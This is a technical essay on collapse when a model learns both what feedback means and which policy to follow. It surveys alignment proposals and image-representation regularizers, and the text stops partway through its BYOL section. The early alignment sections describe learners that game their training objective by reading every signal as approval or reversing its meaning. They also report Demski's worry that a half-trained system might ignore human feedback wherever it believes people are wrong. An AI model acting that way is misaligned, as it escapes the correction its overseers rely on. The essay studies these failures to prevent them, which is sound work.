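# Preventing collapse when a model learns what feedback means and what it recommends at the same time

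## What goes wrong when a signal's meaning and its advice are learned together

Most systems that learn from feedback interpret it by a fixed rule. For example, a thumbs-up counts as plus one and a thumbs-down as minus one, and the system is trained to behave in ways that get thumbs-ups. Some researchers want the system to learn the rule too, because human feedback is often ambiguous or mistaken, and sometimes comes in a form that nobody has labelled. But learning the rule and the behaviour together can often lead to what researchers call collapse, where the system satisfies its training objective with a trivial solution, such as interpreting every signal as approval.

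### Two buttons and two lights

Picture a device with two buttons, A and B. After each press it shows a green light or a red one. Button A brings up green nine times in ten, button B one time in ten. The builder meant green as "good" and red as "bad", but nobody tells the learner so. The learner has to find a *decoder* $r$, which gives each colour a reward between 0 and 1, and a *policy* $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions (here, just the probability of pressing each button). The obvious thing to maximise is the average decoded reward,

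$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_a \pi(a) \sum_y p(y \mid a)\, r(y),$$

where $p(y \mid a)$ is the chance that button $a$ brings up colour $y$.

The intended solution decodes green as 1 and red as 0, always presses A, and scores 0.9. If the decoder instead maps both colours to 1, the score rises to 1 whichever button the learner presses. No reward exceeds 1, so ignoring the colour in this way maximises $J$, and a better optimiser would only find this solution sooner. Every policy then gets the same score, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing between buttons.

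Suppose the designer requires the decoder to give one colour 1 and the other 0. This still allows two readings. If green is good, the learner presses A and scores 0.9. If red is good, it presses B, which shows red nine times in ten, and also scores 0.9. If B showed green only one time in twenty, the reversed reading would score 0.95 and win. The device's statistics determine which reading wins, regardless of what the builder intended. Subtracting the score of a learner that presses at random doesn't solve this either. It lowers the score of the empty reading, which gives both colours the same value, to 0, but the other two readings still tie at 0.4.

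The reversed reading is also the worse mistake for the builder. A learner that reads everything as good might press at random and get green half the time, while one that swaps the colours' meanings presses B every time and gets green one time in ten.

Breaking the tie requires an *anchor*, which is information from outside the joint optimisation that fixes part of the signal's meaning. One labelled press would be enough, as would a policy known to be bad. Interaction-grounded learning, a family of methods for learning from unexplained feedback, has used such a policy.

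### Four failures

The *interpretation* is the learned mapping from signals to what they imply about the objective. An interpretation that outputs a reward is a *decoder*. The *objective* is what the learner infers it should pursue, whether a reward function, a preference ordering or a set of labels. It differs from the *training objective*, which is the score the training procedure optimises ($J$ in the toy case). A *degenerate* or *trivial solution* scores well on the training objective but carries little or no information about what the learner was supposed to learn.

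A model that reads both colours as good has undergone *constant collapse*, where every input receives the same output. Swapping the colours' meanings is a *sign flip*, which still distinguishes the colours but reverses what they mean.

The other two failures can appear if the device also has an amber light for "passable", worth 0.5 to the builder, and a button C that always turns it on. If the designer requires only that some colour be read as 1 and some colour as 0, the decoder can read both green and amber as 1. It still separates bad presses from the rest, but C now scores 1 while A scores 0.9, so the learner settles permanently on "passable". This is *partial collapse*, in which the output loses some of the information but continues to vary.

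The last failure is the *wrong concept*. Suppose the lights dim as a battery runs down, and some buttons drain it faster than others. A decoder that treats bright as good and dim as bad, whatever the colour, is consistent and informative, but the information is about the battery.

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a network computes to represent an input. In constant collapse, every input gets the same list, and in partial collapse, the lists vary along only some of the available dimensions. A *reward model* is a network, usually trained on human comparisons, that gives a situation or a piece of text a numerical score for how good it is. The *likelihood* of some data is the probability that a model assigns to it, and much of training consists of raising that probability.

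*Entropy*, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, measures how unpredictable a quantity is. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a constant has zero. The *KL divergence*, $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, measures how badly a distribution $q$ approximates a distribution $p$, and is zero only when they match. *Mutual information*, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$.

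For the three-light device, with all three colours equally frequent in the data, the colour carries 1.58 bits, and the readings compare as follows.

| Reading | Green, amber, red | Button chosen | Training score | Worth to the builder | Bits kept about colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1, 0.5, 0 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.58 |
| Constant collapse | 1, 1, 1 | any | 1 | depends on the button | 0 |
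| Sign flip | 0, 0.5, 1 | B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.58 |
| Partial collapse | 1, 1, 0 | C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Wrong concept | ignores colour | whichever spares the battery | depends on the battery | depends on the button | 0, if brightness is unrelated to colour |

The last column matters for what a safeguard can do. A sign flip preserves all the information, so a safeguard that only requires more information cannot detect it. Learning the wrong concept is harder to fix. One reliable label corrects a sign flip, but a learner that has been tracking the battery has to start over and learn to track something else.

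### Why anyone would learn the interpretation

Interpreting feedback with a fixed rule would avoid this problem, but people rarely give feedback in a form that such a rule handles well. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn where its owner wants it to recharge. The owner might tell it "Great job", or "You should have gone to the living room", or that she doesn't like seeing it in the kitchen. The first remark evaluates what the robot did, the second names something it didn't do, and the third is about a place. A rule that counts positive and negative words would extract almost no information from the second.

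In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the more general case, using language learning as his model. A child learns a language from people who make mistakes and from grammar rules that hold only most of the time. No speaker, textbook or body of text is the final authority. Yet nearly everyone learns correct usage, and some learn it better than their teachers.

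Demski drew from this the principle that any one piece of feedback may be wrong. Statistics already has ways to handle doubtful feedback. In a Jeffrey update, the learner adopts a stated probability instead of certainty, such as 90% that a picture shows a cat, 9% a dog and 1% anything else. With virtual evidence, the teacher supplies only the strength and direction of the evidence, and the learner works out the final probability. Later evidence can overturn a label under either method, but neither gives the learner a way to revise what the label *meant*, which Demski also wanted. A system might discover that his feedback gets worse right before lunch. It might conclude that "fruit or vegetable" is a poor way to divide up food, and should then keep what it learned from the old labels about particular foods. It should also know that people who call something "weird" often mean unusual and sometimes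 mean bad.

The general solution to all of these is to learn a mapping from the feedback people give to what they mean by it. Demski immediately noticed a problem with this. A loss function, the quantity that training minimises, already contains an interpretation of the data, so if that interpretation can be revised, there seems to be no fixed loss function to minimise. Adding another level of learning doesn't remove the problem. A designer who cannot write down human values can have a machine learn them, but must then specify how it should learn. If the machine learns that too, the designer must specify how it should learn to learn.

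Demski's list of requirements follows from this. Three concern feedback in general. The learner should cope with any piece of it being corrupt, accept it when it is uncertain, and be able to reinterpret it. Three concern the regress. No level has a loss function that anyone should optimise without limit, so learning should go on at every level, and since there are infinitely many levels, they should share what they learn. The last three say that people should be able to give feedback on the reasoning behind an answer, that no part of the system should be exempt from this feedback, and that the system should generalise from it instead of ruling out one bad hypothesis at a time.

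Demski presented that as a wish list. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the agenda for the Alignment Forum, thought that learning the mapping restates the specification problem without solving it. They also doubted that every system that examines itself would reach the same conclusions about feedback. The toy case supports them on a small scale, since two decoders, each in perfect agreement with its own policy, reach opposite conclusions about the colour green.

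Demski's follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, comes closest to naming the collapse problem. He split "reinterpretable feedback" into two requirements. *Arbitrary reinterpretation* lets the system completely reinterpret feedback using a rich model of what people mean. *Robust listening* requires that the system never reach a state where it ignores people altogether. The two are in tension because a system that can freely reinterpret feedback "can ignore anything".

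Demski's proposed solution builds on the quantilizer, a deliberately mild optimiser that samples from the top fraction $q$ of a distribution people believe to be mostly safe, instead of taking the best option. If that distribution has a chance $c$ of catastrophe, the quantilizer's chance is at most $c/q$. Demski proposed to quantilize over question-answering systems, which then supply both the safe distribution and the standard of judgement for the next round. This repeats until a further round changes nothing. The first round takes human feedback literally and discards the systems that violate it. This literal reading is an anchor in the sense used above, and only later rounds may reinterpret the feedback.

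Demski was not convinced that it would hold. He wrote that in a practical version, a half-trained system could easily start ignoring feedback on exactly the matters where it was sure people were wrong. There should also be many value systems as coherent as the intended one, each able to sustain itself from round to round. Selecting the intended one requires a very small $q$, below $c$, but then the bound $c/q$ exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A commenter on the post suggests sampling only systems close to the current one, using a measure of closeness under which no nearby system has its values flipped, but concedes that a nearby system might keep its values and still *prefer* a flip, which the next round would carry out.

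### Is a fixed, imperfect reading good enough?

Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, argued in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II* that Demski was asking for more than anyone needs. Shah said a method of interpreting feedback only has to be good enough to produce good outcomes, and that treating the feedback as uncertain often helps. His example was Boltzmann rationality, the usual model in preference learning. In this model, a person chooses an option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$, so better options are more likely and no option is impossible.

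Demski replied that Boltzmann rationality was a perfect example of his own point. It works for current systems, but it assumes that a person's most likely action is the one they value most, and psychologists have found many situations where most people get the answer wrong. A powerful system that relied on the model in those situations would mistake the common error for what people prefer. He asked whether any fixed way of interpreting feedback would still work if an arbitrarily capable system used it.

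Shah agreed about the flaw, but he did not expect any fixed reading of feedback to scale without limit, "except in some vacuous sense". One of his vacuous cases was a system that takes all feedback to mean that it should shut down, which is a safe but useless form of constant collapse. He wanted people instead to notice when a method stops working, repair it, and carry on. He also distinguished the training scheme from the trained system. Researchers had trained a model to summarise text using the crude Boltzmann reading, and training with the same reading might produce a language model that interprets instructions with some sense of what people mean. The trained model would then do the careful interpretation, and the loss function could stay simple.

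Demski granted that his agenda might miss several of the important problems. He defended it by arguing that designers who keep improving their loss functions by hand will eventually want to automate that work, and that he was thinking ahead to that stage.

Practice has mostly followed Shah, and the Boltzmann model is still the default. His argument is stronger for some failures than for others. Anyone watching will usually notice quickly if a system reads everything as approval or has approval backwards. But a system that has merged two shades of approval, or that tracks something which merely accompanies approval, may look fine until circumstances change, so "notice and repair" is much less reassuring in those cases. Shah and Demski still disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Shah would hold a simple interpretation fixed throughout training and Demski would hold one fixed in the first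 round, so neither would have a system learn the interpretation and the objective together without any constraint.

### Why the empty answer scores so well

In machine learning, "collapse" also refers to the gradual degradation of generative models trained on the output of earlier models. There the data get worse with each generation, but the collapse discussed here can happen even with excellent data, because the training objective rewards the model for ignoring them.

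The reason is easiest to see next to ordinary supervised learning, where a network makes a prediction and a person supplies the label. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the label, and $q(z \mid x)$ the probability that the network assigns to label $z$ on seeing $x$. The average loss, measured as negative log likelihood, splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Z \mid X)] = H(Z \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\big).$$

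The first term measures how unpredictable the labels are given the input. When a person supplies the labels, this term is fixed, and training can only reduce the second term, by predicting better. If the system also chooses the labels, so that $Z$ is its own reading of some signal, training can change the first term too, which equals $H(Z) - I(Z;X)$. Training can shrink it by making the labels depend more closely on the input, which is the intended result, or by making the labels less varied. If every signal gets the same label, $H(Z)$ falls to zero, the prediction becomes trivial, and the whole loss vanishes regardless of the data.

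The same problem can arise with any loss that measures the disagreement between two quantities and is lowest when they match, not just with log likelihood. If the data fix one quantity, training has to fit the other to the data, but if training can change both, it can make them match by setting both to the same constant. The two-button device has a related problem. Its score is high when the policy produces outputs that the decoder rates highly, and the easiest way to achieve this is for the decoder to rate every output highly.

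Training may not reach an empty optimum even when one exists, because a network starts from a particular point and moves in small steps. Some safeguards remove the empty optimum, for instance by keeping $H(Z)$ high, while others leave it in place and steer training away from it. Even a safeguard that rules out constants completely leaves the sign undetermined, because swapping the names of the labels changes no term in the equation. Determining the sign requires either an anchor or an assumption about the person giving the signals, such as the assumption that people choose their signals in order to be understood (a communication prior).

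## Loss terms that rule out constant representations

Researchers who train image encoders without labels ran into this problem early, and they have the most explicit remedies for it. Their standard method is *joint-embedding learning*. Take a photograph, crop and recolour it at random, then do so again, and pass the two results, called *views*, through the same network $f$. Both views show the same thing, so the network should give them similar embeddings, and training minimises their disagreement:

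$$L_{\text{agree}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2.$$

Researchers train the network without labels, hoping that an encoder that ignores cropping and colour will keep information about what the picture shows. To check, they freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, on its embeddings with real labels. Most of the percentages below are this probe's accuracy, usually on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

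An encoder that gives every image the same embedding has $L_{\text{agree}} = 0$, the lowest possible value. Some methods add a predictor, a second network that guesses one embedding from another, but this does not rule out constant embeddings. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that a constant encoder, with a predictor that always outputs the same constant, brings both losses to zero. Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, trained a standard image network on agreement alone, and it collapsed.

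### Comparing each image with others

The oldest remedy is to make the network tell images apart. Siamese networks did this in 1993, and around 2020 two methods called SimCLR and MoCo made it the leading approach. Their usual loss is InfoNCE, which Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, set out alongside its rivals. For an embedding $z$ and $K$ candidates, one of which, $z^+$, is the other view of the same image, the loss is

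$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_j)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from far ones. The other $K-1$ candidates are the *negatives*.

Under a constant encoder every similarity equals 1, so the fraction is $1/K$ and the loss is $\ln K$. With 256 candidates that is 5.55, the same as guessing at random. An encoder that matches the two views perfectly and puts all the negatives at right angles to them has a loss of about 0.01 if $\tau$ is 0.1, but 4.55 if $\tau$ is 1. A poorly chosen temperature can therefore leave an informative encoder with little advantage over a constant one. The mutual information between the two views' embeddings is at least $\ln K$ minus the expected loss, and this lower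 bound is zero for a constant encoder.

A constant representation therefore no longer minimizes the loss, but the push away from it is weak when the embeddings are close together. All the similarities then approach 1, and the loss has no preferred direction in which to separate the embeddings. In experiments by Giakoumoglou and colleagues with a small network on STL-10, another image collection, contrastive training reached 51.6% without an explicit spreading term and 55.0% with one. Contrastive methods also tend to need many negatives, which require large batches or a stored queue of old embeddings.

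### Penalties on variance and covariance

In 2021 Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun dropped the negatives and penalised the statistics of the batch directly. Their method, VICReg, keeps the agreement loss and adds two terms. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of a batch of $d$-dimensional embeddings $Z$, the terms are

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} \max\!\big(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{C_{jj} + \epsilon}\,\big), \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

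The first term penalizes each dimension whose standard deviation falls below $\gamma$, normally 1. A constant $\epsilon$, normally 0.0001, is added to the variance before taking the square root, which keeps the gradient finite when the variance is zero. A constant encoder has no variance, so its penalty in every dimension is $1 - \sqrt{0.0001} = 0.99$, nearly the full margin $\gamma$.

The covariance term $c$ is zero for a constant encoder, because outputs that never vary have zero covariance. The term is included to penalize an encoder that satisfies $v$ by computing one varying number and copying it into all $d$ dimensions. With 256 dimensions and unit variance, $c$ is 255 for such an encoder.

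Barlow Twins, which Jure Zbontar and colleagues published the same year, folds agreement and variation into one matrix. It rescales each dimension to unit variance across the batch, computes the correlation $R_{ij}$ between dimension $i$ of one view and dimension $j$ of the other, and minimises

$$\sum_i (1 - R_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} R_{ij}^2.$$

For a constant encoder, the correlation is zero divided by zero. Software normally adds a small number to the denominator, which makes the correlation 0, so the loss is 1 per dimension.

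Adding a variance penalty does not by itself ensure that collapse has a higher loss than an informative representation. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), which uses VICReg-style terms in a robot's predictive model, corrects the common claim that it does. If the variance term has weight $\lambda_v$, a collapsed encoder has a total loss of $\lambda_v(\gamma - \sqrt{\epsilon})$. The penalty rules out collapse as an optimal solution only if some informative encoder has a lower total loss. If the two views have so little in common that any informative encoder represents them very differently, a constant encoder may still have the lowest loss when $\lambda_v$ is small.

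A high loss at collapse also doesn't guarantee a gradient that leads away from it. VICReg's variance term has zero gradient at full collapse, because its derivative with respect to an embedding is proportional to that embedding's distance from the batch average, which is zero when all the embeddings coincide. This contradicts Giakoumoglou and colleagues' claim that an explicit regulariser keeps a strictly positive gradient even at full collapse. The method still works because randomly initialised networks don't start exactly at collapse, and the term amplifies small differences between embeddings.

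### When only some dimensions collapse

The copying encoder is an extreme case of partial collapse, which researchers call *dimensional collapse*. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) defines collapse as complete if the covariance matrix is zero, and dimensional if the matrix's rank is below the number of dimensions.

Exact rank is a poor measure in practice, because a trace of noise in every direction makes it full. RankMe, a measure from 2023, counts dimensions by how much they are used. It takes the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix of embeddings, which say how far the embeddings extend in each principal direction, turns them into proportions, and exponentiates their entropy:

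$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. With singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the exact rank is still 4, but RankMe gives 2.2. Another common measure, the participation ratio, squares the sum of the covariance eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their squares. If the embeddings are centred, it gives 1.06 for the same singular values, because squaring makes the largest direction dominate. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

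### Prescribing the whole distribution

VICReg and Barlow Twins are now used mainly as baselines. Since November 2025, the main reference point for explicit safeguards against collapse has been *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025). A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by predicting the embedding of one view from another. Balestriero and LeCun compared the existing ways of preventing collapse, including stop-gradients and slowly updated copies of the network, to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They wanted a single term with a theory behind it.

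Balestriero and LeCun criticize VICReg because means and covariances don't determine a distribution. Suppose two coordinates always lie on one of two diagonals that form an X. Each coordinate can be a standard Gaussian and the two can be uncorrelated, yet either one determines the other up to its sign. This distribution satisfies VICReg's penalties. Balestriero and LeCun prove that matching any finite number of moments still allows cases like this, and that adding more moments makes training unstable.

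They therefore prescribe the whole distribution, an *isotropic* Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Their argument assumes that nobody knows what the embeddings will be used for. If some directions have more variance than others, a regularised linear classifier will do worse on at least one task than it would with equal variances. For two kinds of non-linear classifier, they show that only the isotropic Gaussian minimises the main part of the error, given a fixed total spread and some smoothness conditions.

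Testing whether a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is Gaussian is hard, so their regulariser, SIGReg, tests one direction at a time:

1. Draw $M$ random unit vectors $a$, typically 1,024, and draw new ones at every training step.
2. Project all $N$ embeddings in the batch onto each vector, which gives $N$ ordinary numbers per direction.
3. Compute their empirical characteristic function, $\hat\varphi_a(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{it\,a^\top z_n}$, a transform that determines a distribution completely.
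4. Compare it with the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, $e^{-t^2/2}$, and average over directions:

$$\text{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{a} N\int \big|\hat\varphi_a(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\, e^{-t^2/2}\, dt.$$

A theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that a distribution is standard Gaussian if every one-dimensional projection of it is standard Gaussian. The full loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the agreement loss plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, and the recommended $\lambda$ is 0.05.

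For a constant encoder, $\hat\varphi_a(t)$ has absolute value 1 at every $t$. The penalty for collapse is smallest at the origin, where the integral is 0.409, so a constant encoder's penalty is at least $0.409N$, or about 105 for a batch of 256. For Gaussian samples, the penalty averages about 1.06 at any batch size. It is above zero because a finite sample never matches its distribution perfectly.

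LeJEPA worked without the usual tricks for preventing collapse. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 network designs from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all of them reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. On the full ImageNet-1k, they report 79% for a large vision transformer in their abstract. They found that the training loss, which needs no labels, had a rank correlation of about 85% with accuracy on the later task, rising to nearly 99% after a correction for $\lambda$. The loss in older methods of this kind did not indicate later accuracy, so people needed labels to tell which runs had gone well.

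The tables don't fully support some of the claims. Averaged over eight datasets with all the labels available, LeJEPA's 304-million-parameter transformer scored 79.5%. I-JEPA, an earlier method that relies on a slowly updated target, scored 78.5% with twice the parameters and three times the training epochs, but an improved I-JEPA scored 80.7%. LeJEPA's accuracy also depends on its settings. With four views per image, using one full-size view instead of two lowered accuracy from 72% to 53%.

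Other groups soon adopted the regulariser. *LeCellModel* (2026), a model of gene expression in cells, relies on SIGReg alone to prevent collapse, and training became less stable when VICReg replaced it. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) added SIGReg to I-JEPA, which raised the effective rank from 107 to 186. The gains were smaller in a robot navigation model. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.9% with a prediction loss and no regulariser, 93.3% with VICReg, 93.9% with SIGReg and 95.0% with VISReg, a related 2026 regulariser. Even the model without a regulariser navigates well, presumably because the navigation task trains the same representation and helps keep it informative.

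### What the Gaussian test lets through

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) disputed both halves of LeJEPA's argument, starting with the test. They built batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined each batch to a smaller subspace, and adjusted the points within it to minimize SIGReg. They then checked whether the score could pass for that of a true Gaussian sample at the usual 5% level. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

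Taking more random directions didn't help because the signal was only slightly larger than the sampling noise. If the embeddings are confined to $r$ of $d$ dimensions but have the right total variance, the variance of their projections differs from one direction to the next. The signal is the variance of these projected variances across directions, which is $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$. The noise is the variance of the sample variance of $N$ true Gaussian samples, which is about $2/N$. For $r = 48$ and $d = 64$, the signal is 0.010, and with a batch of 256 the noise is 0.008. A batch of 1,024 lowers the noise to 0.002, and the test did then reject the confined batches.

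SIGReg still guards against constant collapse, which it penalises a hundred times more heavily than a Gaussian sample. But the theorem doesn't fully support the claim that LeJEPA eliminates collapse by construction, because it concerns infinitely many directions and the true distribution, while training uses a few hundred images at a time.

Das and Chaudhari also criticized the choice of the Gaussian itself. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. The agreement loss works against this independence. If the views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by $D_i$, the loss is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$, so training can reduce it by giving short embeddings to ambiguous images, whose views disagree most. Trained LeJEPA encoders do this, and Das and Chaudhari think they should, because a short embedding then marks an image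 the network is unsure about.

Their replacement, PolarReg, pushes the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them toward the distributions they would have under a Gaussian, but lets length depend on direction. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over three runs, SIGReg reached 78.9%. An early version of the new penalty reached 80.0% when it also forced length to be independent of direction, and 81.0% when it did not. On ImageNet-1k, PolarReg matched LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs and finished 1.8 points higher. These results don't contradict Balestriero and LeCun's optimality result, which covers the worst case over all possible tasks, because classifying photographs is apparently not that worst case.

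### Maximising entropy with a learned score

In November 2026, Kappiyath and colleagues, including LeCun, introduced EBReg, which tries to raise the entropy of the embeddings without prescribing a distribution. Entropy is hard to compute in high dimensions, but its gradient is easier to obtain through the *score*, the direction in which the density of embeddings increases fastest. Moving every embedding against the score spreads them out.

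Training alternates between two steps. First, with the encoder frozen, a small network learns to predict the Gaussian noise that the procedure has added to the embeddings, and its prediction, divided by the noise level $\sigma$ and negated, estimates the score $s$. Then, with the score frozen, the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{agree}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(\tilde h)^\top \tilde h\big],$$

where $\tilde h$ is an embedding plus fresh noise. A normalisation step fixes the overall scale, since otherwise the encoder could raise entropy just by making all its numbers larger. With the total variance fixed, the highest-entropy distribution is the isotropic Gaussian, so in that case EBReg and LeJEPA aim at the same target.

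The noise is essential because, if the embeddings lie on a flat sheet, a clean score at a point on the sheet has no component leading off it and can't restore a lost dimension. Even with noise, the pushes off the sheet average to zero when a dimension has collapsed completely. Kappiyath and colleagues prove that exact collapse is a stationary point here too, but an unstable one, because under simplifying assumptions a small variance in a direction grows by a fixed fraction at each step. They add that this doesn't guarantee recovery in full training.

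Their main comparison gave each pair of rivals the same network, data and training schedule of 100 epochs:

| Network | Method | Linear probe (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Agreement only | collapsed | – |
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | 68.02 | 1,368 |
| ResNet-50 | SIGReg | 66.42 | 1,256 |
| ResNet-50 | EBReg | 67.92 | 1,431 |
| ViT-L | SIGReg | 75.32 | 648 |
| ViT-L | EBReg | 75.57 | 759 |
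| ViT-H | Improved I-JEPA | 79.33 | 527 |
| ViT-H | Improved I-JEPA with EBReg | 79.41 | 957 |

EBReg always produces the highest-rank representations, but its accuracy is roughly level with that of the best alternative. It is also sensitive to hyperparameters. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.34 to 0.5 lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 4.5 points, and doubling the number of score updates lowered it by nearly 10. This may be partly because the loss penalizes collapse only weakly under heavy noise. At the chosen $\sigma$ of 4.5, if the embeddings have unit variance, the noise is much larger than the variation in the embeddings, and a constant encoder's smoothed entropy is only about 6 nats below the maximum, summed over all 256 dimensions.

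### A likelihood that rewards shrinking

It is tempting to think that a proper probability model would make these extra terms unnecessary. In March 2026 Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, proposed to join the embeddings of the two views into one vector $z$ with $d$ dimensions and fit a Gaussian to it. The loss is the negative log likelihood, up to a constant:

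$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i} z_i^\top C^{-1} z_i + \frac{1}{2}\log|C|.$$

The paper presents this as an objective with built-in control over variance and covariance, which can mitigate collapse. It would have that control for ordinary data, because the first term grows without bound when the covariance $C$ is too small, the second grows when $C$ is too large, and the data fix the balance between them.

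The encoder can change the embeddings, unlike ordinary data. Suppose $C$ is the covariance of the current batch, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$. Then the first term equals $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(C^{-1}C) = d/2$, whatever the embeddings are. Training can therefore reduce only the log-determinant, which falls without limit as the embeddings shrink. Each halving of the embeddings lowers the loss by $d\ln 2$, or about 177 when $d$ is 256. By contrast, the entropy of the labels in the previous section's discrete case could not fall below zero.

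The paper itself identifies this problem and calls it the "Mahalanobis Trace Trap". Its first remedy is to flip the sign and minimise $-\frac{1}{2}\log|C|$, which makes the embeddings spread out. The embeddings also need to be scaled to unit length or bounded some other way, because otherwise the flipped loss falls without limit as they grow. The training recipe lists this scaling as optional.

Flipping the sign also damages the agreement between views. For Gaussian variables, with $C_{cc}$ and $C_{tt}$ the covariances of the two views and $I$ their mutual information,

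$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log|C| = \tfrac{1}{2}\log|C_{cc}| + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|C_{tt}| - I.$$

The original loss rewards both shrinking and mutual information, so flipping it rewards spreading but also *penalises* mutual information. Huang notes that matched views would drift to unrelated positions, but the equation shows that the loss would actively push them there. A separate agreement loss is needed to pull them back together, and the single-Gaussian model in the paper's image-generation experiment has one.

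The other remedies stop computing $C$ from the current batch. Instead, $C$ can be a trained parameter, the output of a network that takes only one view as input, or a fixed constant used with a memory of past embeddings. The first term then has an effect again. But according to the paper, if training can still adjust the covariance, the encoder and the covariance can shrink together, and the loss again goes to minus infinity. The likelihood therefore needs a spreading term or a fixed scale, much like the methods it was meant to replace.

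The paper's benchmark provides little evidence about whether the likelihood prevents collapse, because the version tested combined the memory with a contrastive loss and a slowly updated target, both of which also guard against collapse. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, that version scored 74.5%, against 81.5% for SimCLR. Huang also tried the version with a trained covariance but left it out of the comparison because it was unstable or needed more tuning.

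### Variation in what?

All the working methods in this section force the embeddings to vary, but they force little else. An encoder could memorise the training set and assign each photograph its own random Gaussian vector, the same for every view. Its agreement loss would be zero, VICReg's penalties would be close to zero in a large batch, InfoNCE would be near its minimum at a low temperature, and the embeddings would have exactly the distribution that SIGReg targets. Yet two photographs of the same dog would be no closer together than a photograph of a dog and one of a lorry.

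Real networks don't usually end up there, because it is easier for them to learn similar embeddings for similar images, and because the choice of views determines what they learn to ignore. If every view keeps the original colours, a network can make the views agree by encoding colour, and it may neglect shape. Randomly recolouring the views prevents this. Much of the embeddings' meaning therefore comes from the person who designed the views. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) reports a proof that, under the right assumptions, agreement plus a Gaussian regulariser recovers the underlying factors of the world "up to a linear map", which can still mix the factors together or reverse their signs.

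In the experiments, adding EBReg to the largest network in the table raised its effective rank from 527 to 957 but its accuracy by only 0.08 points. Giakoumoglou and colleagues treat low accuracy despite a healthy rank as a separate failure from both kinds of collapse. *Vision-Predictor-Action* similarly notes that a robot's embedding can vary a great deal while tracking nuisance factors and missing what matters for the task.

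For the device with the green and red lights, a variance penalty would stop the learner from reading both colours as good, but it wouldn't prevent a sign flip, where the learner reads green as bad and red as good. It could even push the learner towards tracking the battery. If the learner happened to press only good buttons for a while, every light would be green, and the learner could most easily satisfy the penalty by varying its readings with the brightness of the lights, which depends on the battery.

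## Stop-gradients, predictors and slowly updated targets

Unlike some methods, BYOL and SimSiam, both from 2020, have no term that penalizes a constant encoder, and such an encoder still minimizes their loss. Training usually doesn't produce one, because the updates don't follow the gradient of that loss.

### BYOL and SimSiam

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, started from an odd observation. They froze a network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its embeddings. A linear probe on the random network reached 1.4% on ImageNet, but a probe on the second network reached 18.8%. Predicting bad targets had produced a representation better than the targets, so it made sense to use the improved network as the next target and repeat. Their method, BYOL, does this continuously:

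1. An *online* network embeds one view of an image. A small extra network, the *predictor*, tries to turn that embedding into the one that a *target* network computes for the other view.
2. Training treats the target's output as a constant, so no update flows through it. This is the *stop-gradient*.
3. After each step, the target's weights $\xi$ move slightly towards the online weights $\theta$, by $\xi \leftarrow m\xi + (1-m)\theta$. The target is therefore a moving average of past online networks. In the main runs $m$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1.

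The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target, both scaled to unit length. BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

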